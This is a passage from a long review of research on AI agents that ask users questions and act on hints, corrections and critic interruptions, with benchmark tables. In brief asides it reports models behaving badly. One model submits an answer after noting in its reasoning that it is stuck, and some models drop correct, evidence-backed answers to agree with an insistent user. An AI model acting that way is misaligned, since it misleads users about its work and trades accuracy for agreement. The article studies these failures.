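| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
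| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of only one question per SQL task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

The benchmark is also strict, because a task counts as solved only if the agent fills every gap. An agent that notices each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently of the others, would notice all four in only 14% of attempts. In everyday tasks, missing one gap usually matters less. If a travel agent asks about the budget but forgets to ask about breakfast, the trip may still be good.

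Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking with 79.7% of tasks solved, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.3%. In the original comparison of four models, the best combined result was 24%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Not all of the difference is progress, because Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro has risen from 20% to 35.3%, so something about the test or the way Scale Labs runs it must have changed. Within the current ranking, the best score is still about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

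Asking well is also a separate skill from solving the task. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a later version of the benchmark that supplied the original software tasks. The same model solves 57% of HiL-Bench. The tasks and tools differ, so the gap between the scores doesn't show exactly how much having to ask lowers performance, but lack of programming ability is unlikely to explain most of it.

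Training can improve an agent's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. According to Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, a score combining the share of relevant questions with the share of gaps found rose by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, and the agent also solved more tasks. A model trained only on SQL tasks also asked better questions about software, so it had learned more than which details are often missing from database requests.

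### Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

In all these tests, the user's wishes stay the same throughout the task, but over months of use they may change. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, compared questions an agent asks before acting with corrections the user makes afterwards. The agent saves what it learns in a memory for each user and checks it before its next task.

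They used two settings. In the first, a simulated household robot had to choose the right object or location for each of 40 simulated users, whose wishes depended on the situation. One user normally drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. In the second, a shopping agent had to pick one of three products for each of 20 users, or none if all three had an unacceptable feature. Each experiment had four phases:

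1. The agent starts with an empty memory and learns from users' feedback.
2. It does new tasks for the same users, without feedback.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent goes through the tasks from the first phase again, with feedback.
4. It does new tasks under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

The table gives the percentage of tasks done correctly in the two phases without feedback.

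| Feedback while learning | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of feedback | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections afterwards | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Asking questions helped most at the very beginning. An agent that could ask made fewer mistakes on its first tasks, whereas one that relied on corrections had to get something wrong before it could learn. Over time, however, agents learned more from corrections than from questions, even before anyone's preferences had changed.

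When preferences changed, the household robot that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Once it had saved a preference, it no longer saw any uncertainty and stopped asking. Similarly, a travel-booking agent could keep choosing the cheapest flight for someone who always took it as a student but now travels for work.

The shopping results fit this explanation less well. The agent that could only ask questions scored 56.0% after the change, up from 34.4% before it. It still did worse than the agents that received corrections, but its outdated notes clearly did not hold it back the way they held back the robot.

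Liang and colleagues also give a formula for how the two kinds of feedback work together. Suppose an agent does T tasks, of which a share γ are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. For each ambiguous task, the agent asks k questions with m possible answers each. The expected number of mistakes is then at most about

K + γ·T·m^(−k).

The first term counts one mistake for each change of preference, made before the user corrects the agent. The second shrinks with every question, because a good question with four possible answers cuts the chance of a mistake to a quarter of what it was. With 100 tasks, 40 of them ambiguous, two changes of preference and one four-way question per ambiguous task, the agent would make at most about 2 + 10 = 12 mistakes.

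This calculation assumes that every answer is true, that each question is as informative as possible and that one correction is enough. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be confused or inconsistent. A wrong answer does more harm if the agent has a memory, because the agent may reuse it until somebody notices. Corrections also have to come in time. It is easy to fix bringing tea instead of coffee, but a correction made after a non-refundable booking can only help with later trips.

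### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the user. It completed more with most general-purpose models in that role, up to 77.8%.

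The simulated users were easier to work with. They tended to give more details at once and to respond politely when something went wrong, whereas people were more likely to complain. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one might say only that they need help with a return. With the real customer, the agent has to work out what else it needs to know, which is the skill that tests of how well agents ask questions are supposed to measure.

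The researchers tried to make one model more realistic by giving it instructions based on these differences. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Although simulated users can make an agent look better, the agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

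The result also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent completed 67.0% of τ-bench's shopping tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference of about 9 points is larger than the average gain from asking questions in IDRBench, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. Researchers who compare runs with and without a user should therefore check that the gain appears with several models playing the user.

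Seshadri and colleagues also tested the agent with people on 18 of these tasks, chosen so that its average success rate with a simulated user was 50%. With participants from the United States, it was 45.2%. This gap is fairly small, but the errors were larger within some groups of tasks and went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three out of five simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. On tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded with 30.8%. Some of the second difference is expected, because the agent may have failed all five runs partly through bad luck.

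A single simulated user also can't represent everyone. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user predicted the second group's results less accurately. An average gain measured with a simulated user could therefore hide that some people benefit much less from being asked questions.

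These two studies compare success rates with real and simulated users, so they do not directly measure how much people's answers improve a result. But they make it likely that the tests in which agents ask simulated users questions overstate the benefit, particularly because those simulated users nearly always know the answer. In HiL-Bench, the simulated user behind ask_human has every missing detail. If a real user were right about each of four details 90% of the time, all four would be right in only 66% of tasks, even if the agent asked perfect questions. Some users would also not have an answer yet, such as someone asked which features they want in their first pair of hiking boots.

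The success rates also don't measure the effort of answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, about four of them irrelevant. The simulated user handles these without effort, but a person might start answering carelessly or switch the questions off.

Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The ask_human tool rejects broad questions that a helpful colleague would probably answer, and in a validation test it missed 9% of the relevant ones. It also provides information only when asked, whereas a person who sees that the agent is about to use the wrong database table can point it out.

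Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. To measure the benefit of asking, the agent would also have to do the smaller set without asking questions, as in IDRBench's ten-task comparison. A few hundred such tasks, with people who have their own preferences and can say "I don't know", would show how much of the gain found with simulated users remains with real ones.

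## Hints and detailed corrections: what changes when the guidance is varied

When an agent asks a question and still fails, the question may have been poor, the answer may have been unhelpful, or the agent may have ignored good advice. Researchers can separate these causes by fixing the task, leaving out the question, and varying only the guidance, from "that's wrong" to a complete solution. In such experiments, more detailed guidance usually helps, but one agent did worse on average with the right solution than without it, and agents often fail to use clear, correct guidance.

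### A reminder and a worked example

The smallest hint in these experiments is a single sentence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, gave six models household chores in a text-based simulation, where the model picks each action from a list. The steps of some chores have a fixed order. To put a heated mug on a side table, the agent has to microwave it first, but an agent already standing at the table with a cold mug often puts it down.

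The researchers collected 116 moments like this and let each model continue from there with one of three prompts. The first had no hint. The second added the sentence "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements". The third added that sentence and the example of a mug that has to be heated before it goes on the table. The researchers wrote both the sentence and the example.

The sentence alone changed the success rate by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. The example raised it from 41.7% to 58.3% for one version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and from 20.8% to 32.1% for OpenAI's GPT Decisions. The rate hardly changed for another model, and it fell from 89.7% to 85.3% for the strongest one, Decider v1.2. That drop is five attempts out of 116, so it may be due to chance, and the model had few failures for the example to fix.

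The reminder probably had so little effect because it gave the models no new information. When the researchers shortened the goal to "heat a mug", the probability one model assigned to the heating steps rose from 14.6% to 77.6%. The model could work out how to heat the mug, but with the full goal it favored the nearby table. Unlike the example, a reminder that order may matter doesn't specify the order. "Look at the arrival time again" has the same weakness for the Lisbon trip, because the agent has already read the arrival time but has no information about why 11 p.m. is a problem.

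The general-purpose models in this test ran with reasoning switched off, so an agent that reasons before acting might benefit more from a short reminder.

In Roig (2025), *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, one task also remained hard despite general advice about procedure. Two of the benchmark's database tasks include hints about the process and clearer column names. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, solved one of them in all 240 attempts and the other in 43% of attempts. On three database tasks without this help, its success rates were 97%, 55% and 48%. The tasks differ, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the hints.

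### From "that's wrong" to the exact repair

Two experiments divide feedback into explicit levels. In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,140 Python programming problems. After each wrong program, the model received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. The feedback could include test results and a comment written by GPT-4o. When playing a novice, GPT-4o mostly put the error messages and test results into words. When playing an expert, it compared the program with the correct one and explained what to change.

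The table gives the percentage of problems that four of the models solved.

| Feedback | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen1.5 32B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 50.8 | 45.4 | 32.0 | 21.8 |
| Novice comment | 50.8 | 45.4 | 32.0 | 21.8 |
| Test results | 67.6 | 64.8 | 45.3 | 23.0 |
| Test results and novice comment | 69.6 | 70.8 | 54.3 | 30.5 |
| Expert comment | 82.3 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 61.7 |
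| Test results and expert comment | 86.2 | 91.8 | 57.1 | 55.2 |

A novice comment alone added nothing, presumably because there was rarely an error message to explain. Combined with test results, it helped the weaker models more than GPT-4o, which could interpret the results without an explanation. Even without test results, the expert comment helped more than the novice comment and test results combined.

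The bottom row breaks the pattern. Adding test results to the expert's comment helped the two strong models, but Qwen1.5 32B dropped from 75.9% to 57.1%. Han and colleagues suspect that weaker models cannot handle complex feedback. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current agent would do much better with a list of failed tests. Still, a longer message can be less useful than a short one with the same correction.

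Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a cleaner scale of feedback. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each of a set of good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three levels of feedback about each error. It and Qwen3-8B then each revised the answers once. The table shows the percentage of errors each model repaired.

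| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, each level of guidance added about three points. It could usually find and repair the error once it was asked to improve the answer. Qwen3-8B gained 10 points from being told that something was wrong, 6 more from being told what was wrong, and another 15 from being given the repair. Weaker agents therefore seem to need the most specific guidance, provided they can follow it.

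These experiments provide more evidence about recoveries than about disruptions. Han and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong programs and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so their feedback could not turn a success into a failure. The results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues allow a rough estimate of both. Out of 2,000 answers, Gemini 3 Flash left about 274 errors in place without feedback. It repaired 205 of these when told how, a recovery rate of 75%. The net gain was about 186 repairs, so with feedback it failed to repair about 19 of the 1,726 errors it had repaired unaided, a disruption rate of 1%.

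One would expect a disruption rate this low if every comment is correct and every answer contains an error. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* had no such guarantee, and they spoiled up to a quarter of the working alarm plans.

### What the agent is missing

A hint helped most in a task where the agent lacked local knowledge. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) first had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, manage two human workers in Cairo by chat. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. The researchers then turned the first two of its five shifts into a simulation, with a language model playing the workers, the shops and the rest of the city.

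In half of the trials, the agent also received a page of notes that the researchers had written but that appeared to come from a previous manager. The notes listed where to buy parts, which electrician would wire the lights, and what mistakes earlier managers had made. They also included a warning that phone stands, which make good lamp bases, were scarce.

Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without the notes (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 2.6) and 9.2 with them (7.4 to 11.2). Each average comes from only five trials, but the difference is too large to be chance. The same page of notes raised Claude Opus 5.5's average from 2.2 lamps to 4.6.

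The notes suited Sol better because Ahmed and Khalil had revised them twice while watching Sol work and added advice about its mistakes. Opus had a different problem. It usually bought every suitable stand in two or three districts and never sent a worker to the districts that had more. The notes included a warning that stands were scarce but no advice on where else to look. The two agents also ran in different software, which may account for some of the gap.

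So the same page can be detailed for one agent and vague for another. The amount of text matters less than whether it covers the point where the agent gets stuck. An agent could also have found much of the page's information by sending workers to more shops, but it did not have time. Someone who has done the job before can supply that information at once, as a colleague who has been to the Lisbon venue could name a good hotel nearby.

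In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) went further and gave the agent the solution. Their 20 tasks come from published AI research, and each hint describes the method the original researchers used. They estimate that an experienced researcher who followed the hint could earn about 80% of the score. Claude Sonnet 4 did the tasks with and without the hints.

| Kind of task | Score without the solution | Score with it |
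|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Filtering data | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Extending a data set | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Designing a loss function (what a model minimises in training) | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Designing a reward | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Building the software around a model | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

The solution helped with loss functions and rewards, where a flawed idea can ruin a whole training run and the agent's own ideas scored poorly, but it hurt everywhere else. Wu and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't implement the published method reliably, and small mistakes in its scripts spoiled the result. Without the solution, the agent chose something simpler that it could get to work. That helps on data tasks, because a roughly correct selection of data still earns points.

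The 20 tasks are split into six groups, so each row is based on only a few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model, and a current one would make fewer mistakes in the scripts. The mechanism could still affect anyone who prescribes an action. If a user tells the agent to book a hotel through the conference's group-rate page and the agent can't complete the form, the user may end up with no hotel, when the agent would otherwise have booked one elsewhere.

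### Clear guidance that agents do not follow

A model may fail to apply a correction even when it is able to. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens under nearly ideal conditions. A model answers a question. If it is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini receives the correct answer, along with the full solution if there is one, and explains the mistake without revealing the answer. A filter removes the answer if it slips through. The model then tries again, up to ten times, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

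The researchers did this with three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 on nine sets of questions, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge and long multiplication. With the Llama models, they also compared these explanations with the bare message that the answer was wrong. The added detail helped here too, raising the final score on a 30-problem mathematics competition by 27 to 33 points, or eight to ten problems.

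But progress mostly stopped after two to four attempts. Jiang and colleagues estimated the score each model would reach if it acted on all the sound feedback it received. On the mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below that score. On the science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. In multiple-choice tests, models often stuck with their first one or two choices, even after learning that these were wrong.

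A language model, o4-mini, classified the errors that the two Claude versions had not fixed after ten attempts. Across the four question sets reported, Claude had not followed clear, accurate feedback in 63% to 100% of these errors. Most of the others came from faulty feedback. People who checked a sample of the classifications agreed with 96% of them.

The researchers tested four explanations and found little support for any of them:

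- Models that were more confident in their first answer were not more resistant to feedback.
- Familiar topics, measured by how many people read about them on Wikipedia, were no more resistant than obscure ones.
- Problems that needed more reasoning steps were not clearly worse.
- The models did not get stuck on the same questions, so a core of impossible questions cannot be the reason.

Making the answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried worked better, but the scores still fell short of the ceiling for unknown reasons.

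### Why real feedback looks more useful

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion using comments real users made in chats. They took 1,000 cases in which a user had objected to an answer and asked models to revise it with and without the objection. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 70% of cases without the objection and 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%.

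The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Jiang and colleagues measure the distance to a perfect result, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure the gain over no feedback. The models in *Feedback Friction* fell short of perfect but still improved a great deal over no feedback. Qwen3-8B also fell well short of a perfect result, since it failed to resolve nearly half of the users' complaints after reading them.

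The problems differ as well. A user who says that a function should return a list has nearly stated the fix. A comment on a competition problem can identify the wrong step, but the model still has to find the right one, and the researchers deliberately withheld the answer. The problems still unsolved after ten rounds of feedback are also the hardest ones, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues stopped after one revision. Their larger model is also newer.

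A language model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint. Its judgments agreed well with a human check for the planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but the agreement was only 0.24 for the real conversations. The gains of 19 and 27 points on the real conversations are therefore much less certain than the gains on planted errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered out complaints that applied only to one person, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it to be vegan. About half of the complaints remained. The study therefore measured the value of a user's diagnosis rather than of private information.

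Anyone who uses a language model to judge an experiment could wrongly conclude that users' corrections are worthless. The researchers took the real cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the issue, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better overall. It chose the one that fixed the issue in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen3-8B's. It seemed to favour stylistic changes over corrections to content.

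### Agents that have the answer and do not use it

All of this evidence comes from single answers or short programs. An agent that searches for information has more opportunities to lose a piece of guidance. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested this with difficult questions whose answers are spread across a collection of about 100,000 documents.

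In one experiment, the conversation contained a tentative guess before the search began. Correct guesses came from the benchmark's answer key, and nearly all wrong ones were answers the same model had given earlier without searching. The table gives the percentage of 100 questions that each agent answered correctly.

| Guess in the conversation | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 13 |
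| Correct | 46 | 34 |
| Wrong | 26 | 19 |

Giving the agents a correct guess helped a lot, but both still failed on more than half of the questions. The guess came with the words "I'm not sure", which gave them some reason to doubt it. An agent that looks for support and finds none may reasonably try another answer.

Another experiment, on about 25 questions, gave the agents evidence instead of a guess and varied how directly they received it. Putting the right page at the top of the first search results raised accuracy by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 for Nemotron, although the second gain could be chance. The agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of these runs. Putting the decisive passage straight into the conversation raised accuracy by 57 and 26 points compared with an unaided search. In 19 of 51 such runs, however, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned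 no answer, even though it had the passage from the start.

A user is therefore likely to help the agent more by pasting the relevant sentence from the airline's baggage rules than by saying that the rules are on the airline's website. Nemotron needs a different remedy, because more information won't help an agent that doesn't stop when it should.

### When the guidance is wrong

The wrong guesses in the table did little harm. Qwen3.5's score fell by 3 points and Nemotron's rose by 6, but neither change means much, because repeating Qwen3.5's runs without any guess shifted its score by 4 points. If Qwen3.5's results are taken at face value, a correct guess raised its score by 17 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3, so tentative guesses would raise it on average even if only about one in six were right.

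This is weak evidence for passing on every hunch, because the agents failed on 71% and 87% of the questions without a guess, which left few correct answers for a wrong guess to change. Wrong guesses did affect which wrong answers the agents gave. The share of runs that ended with the suggested wrong answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron.

Pagadala and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment with agents whose accuracy could fall a long way. They switched off the search tool and supplied passages that contained the answer, so that most models were nearly always right. In one condition, the user then stated a wrong answer, claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it.

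| Model | Correct with no guess | Correct when the user insists on a wrong answer | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 94.1% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 90.2% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 82.4% | 14% |
| Nemotron | 73.2% | 40.3% | 47% |

The last column shows the disruption rate, part of which is random variation because each model answered only once per condition. The models varied widely. Nemotron gave up almost half of its correct answers with the evidence in view, mostly switching to the user's answer. gpt-oss-120b seldom agreed with the user and more often declined to answer, which is safer but no more useful to someone waiting for a booking. All four are open models of moderate size, and the strongest current agents may keep their correct answers more often.

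Evidence protects against wrong guidance only if it contains the answer. When the passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, Nemotron repeated the claim the user insisted on 92.5% of the time, and Gemma 23.9%. When the passages did contain it, the rates were 49.1% and below 1%. A reasonably good agent should therefore notice if a user gets the conference dates wrong, because they are on the conference website. But if the user misremembers when a colleague's flight lands, the agent has nothing to check the time against and will book the shared taxi for the wrong time.

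It is less clear that agents defer to a claim because a user made it. In the search runs, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron ended with the suggested wrong answer 20.3% of the time when the user had offered the guess and 14.7% when it appeared as the agent's own. But the wording also differed, and the agent's version included the phrase "without searching", which may have warned the model that nobody had checked the guess. With identical wording, the average difference disappeared, because Qwen3.5 adopted the wrong guess 7 points more often when it came from the user and Nemotron 7 points less often. Correct guesses also worked better from the user, by 18 and 15 points, but the wording differed there too. How a correction is phrased may matter as much as whether it comes from the user.

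### How sure a user should be before giving details

Except for the comments in real chats, all the correct guidance in these experiments came from a researcher who knew the answer, a benchmark's solution, or a language model that had access to the solution. An ordinary user often only suspects that something is wrong, and can either just say so or also suggest a fix that may be wrong.

The results on planted errors give a rough idea of when suggesting a repair is worthwhile. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89.7% of errors when told only that there was a problem, and 95.6% when also told the right repair. In the worst case, where the model follows every wrong repair and fails, suggesting a repair would beat a plain warning only if the user were right more than 94% of the time (0.897/0.956). For Qwen3-8B, the threshold is 74%. In the best case, where the model rejects every wrong repair and does as well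 as with no feedback, the thresholds fall to 37% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33% for Qwen3-8B.

Real agents fall between these extremes, and the insisting-user results suggest that where they fall depends heavily on the model. In the worst case, the more an agent can do with a plain warning, the more certain the user should be before giving a specific correction. "Something is wrong with the return flight" is then safer than a new date that the user hasn't checked. This applies only to diagnosing errors. If the agent lacks private information such as the user's budget, a warning alone doesn't help, and the user should be as specific as possible.

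## Replayed runs: what happens when the same run is corrected at different steps

A correct message can still come at the wrong step. To find out how much the step matters, researchers restore a recorded run to a chosen point, insert a message or replace an action, let the agent finish, and compare the scores. They can then repeat this at other steps of the same run.

The corrections in these experiments come from a program, usually a second language model. The results therefore show how agents respond to corrections but don't measure how well people would give them.

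### Restoring a run

Suppose an agent planning the Lisbon trip booked a hotel far from the venue. A replay could restore the run to the point just after the flight booking, add "Check the distance to the venue", and let the agent continue. Another replay could add the same sentence ten steps later. If only the earlier message leads to a better hotel, the difference could be due to timing or chance.

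The comparison works only if the agent is back in the same situation. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated back office for an online shop, where a program repeats every recorded action and checks that each response matches the original exactly. Real interfaces are harder to restore. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) resumes failed runs of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The same clicks sometimes led to a different state because of the interface's timing, so the researchers retried each replay up to three times and excluded the cases that still failed. Some studies omit this check. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that REFLECT, an earlier method that inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation, was presented without measuring how faithful its replays were.

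Replays also need a control for random variation between runs. *MASIF* (2026) restored failed runs by teams of agents and continued them without changing anything. In one setting, 42.1% of these runs then succeeded, and correcting a faulty step had no clear additional benefit. In four of the seven settings, however, corrections rescued many more runs than unchanged replays did.

### An accurate critic that lowers success

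Vasudev and colleagues tested whether a program that predicts failure well also prevents it well. Rather than replaying recorded runs, they ran the same tasks with and without a *critic*, a small language model trained to estimate the risk that a run will fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of giving a higher risk score to a randomly chosen step from a failing run than to one from a successful run. Guessing would give 50%.

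The critic could interrupt up to three times per run, whenever it put the risk above 60%. In the rollback condition, the system undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. In the warning condition, the system left the action in place but told the agent that the action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider. Neither interruption specified what was wrong, so both were similar to a user saying "no" without explaining why.

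The three benchmarks were HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining facts), GAIA (30 questions from the benchmark used to test Magentic-UI) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks in a text simulation). The table gives the success rate without the critic, then the range across four versions, which used either rollback or warnings, each with and without an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence.

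| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

No agent improved on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even in the least harmful version. The only gains came on ALFWorld, where the agents failed at least 84% of the time without help.

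Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the agent had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It knew the answer, but the critic interrupted and the agent started searching. The search led to another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

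The same generic warning helped when the agent's first answer was a bad guess, since it makes the agent reconsider its answers whether they are right or wrong. One agent was asked which programme a certain presenter had hosted for decades and guessed *Saturday Night Live*. After three interruptions, it looked the presenter up and found *The Late Late Show*.

The AUROC also overstates how well the critic times its interruptions. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic used all three interruptions on 78, although the agent would have failed on only 42 without it. The agent could therefore have answered at least 36 of those 78 alone. In another test, Qwen-3-8B scored 57% when left alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interruptions at random steps. So the experiment is mostly evidence about a predictor that does well on recorded steps but then interrupts far too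 often, and less about one with perfect foresight.

### When the failure rate is high enough

The earlier condition, p > d/(r + d), was not met on those 100 questions. The critic corrected 7 of the 42 failures (r = 17%) but turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures (d = 19%). At those rates, the critic would help only if the agent failed on more than 53% of the questions. The agent failed on 42%, and the critic's net effect was four fewer correct answers.

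ALFWorld is on the other side of the threshold. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, and the critic had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. The threshold is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, so the critic should help a little:

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

That necessarily matches the gain in the pilot, because the rates come from the same runs. The real test was the full set of 202 tasks, where warnings added 2.8 points and rollback added 2.1. The pilot's estimate was in the right direction but too large.

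The 56% figure is unreliable because it seems to come from a small sample. It is consistent with a pilot of three passes in which 16 runs succeeded without the critic and 9 of those failed with it.

### A low ceiling, and how to get above it

Vasudev and colleagues calculated that rollback would raise HotPotQA scores by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent, if the critic interrupted only runs that were going to fail. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 6.7 to 11.0 points.

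Judging by these figures, interrupting a failing run was less useful than starting again. Perfectly targeted rollback would rescue 18% of Qwen-3-8B's failures and 11% of MiniMax's, while a fresh attempt succeeded on 26% and 31% respectively. The agent may do better when its earlier mistakes and the critic's warnings are not in its context.

Picking the better result is hard, though. A language model that compared only the final answers was right 52% of the time, about the same as chance. A user comparing two itineraries should do better, because the choice depends partly on what they want.

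The low ceiling also applies only to interruptions that contain no information about the error. Canale and Soulis gave 13 strong models the complete records of failed runs and let them replace one action in each. The 62 runs came from smaller agents that recovered by themselves only 3.5% of the time. After the replacement, the original agent continued from there. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over replays with the original action, although its lead over the other models could be chance. One specific replacement action can therefore rescue about half of the runs that look hopeless, at least when the corrector is much more capable than the agent and knows that the run failed.

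In another test, five models worked without that hindsight, watching 87 runs as they unfolded, including 25 that would succeed. They saw each irreversible action before it happened, as a user does at an approval prompt, and could replace one per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A user who can explain afterwards why a run failed might likewise have approved the action that caused the failure.

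### Correcting 1,864 runs at every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, mapped the effect of timing much more thoroughly. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld and two other benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps, and in WebShop, they buy a product that matches a description. The researchers then corrected every run after each step except the last, with four kinds of message:

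- a reflection, in which the agent's own model compares its progress with the goal
- feedback from a critic that checks the work in a copy of the environment and either suggests a corrected action or stays silent
- an exact next action written by a stronger model
- guidance based on notes about mistakes the agent often makes

Letting the agent finish each time produced about 82,000 continuations.

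All four kinds of message did harm when they arrived at a random step of a successful AppWorld run. A run succeeds only if it passes every test, and after a single message, up to 14% of Gemma's runs and 32% of Qwen's failed. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because a run that originally succeeded can only do as well or worse when replayed.

The researchers also tested 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty, such as how much probability it gave to the words it chose. Together, these measures distinguished failing runs from successful ones moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that were good at identifying failing runs were no better than the others at identifying the step where a correction would help, and for Qwen they tended to be worse.

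The model's own estimate of whether its latest step was right was the measure most consistently linked to the step where a message helped, but the typical correlation within a run was only 0.15. The best step also depended on the kind of message. Within a run, the rankings of steps for different messages correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19, so the best step for a reflection is usually not the best step for a prescribed action.

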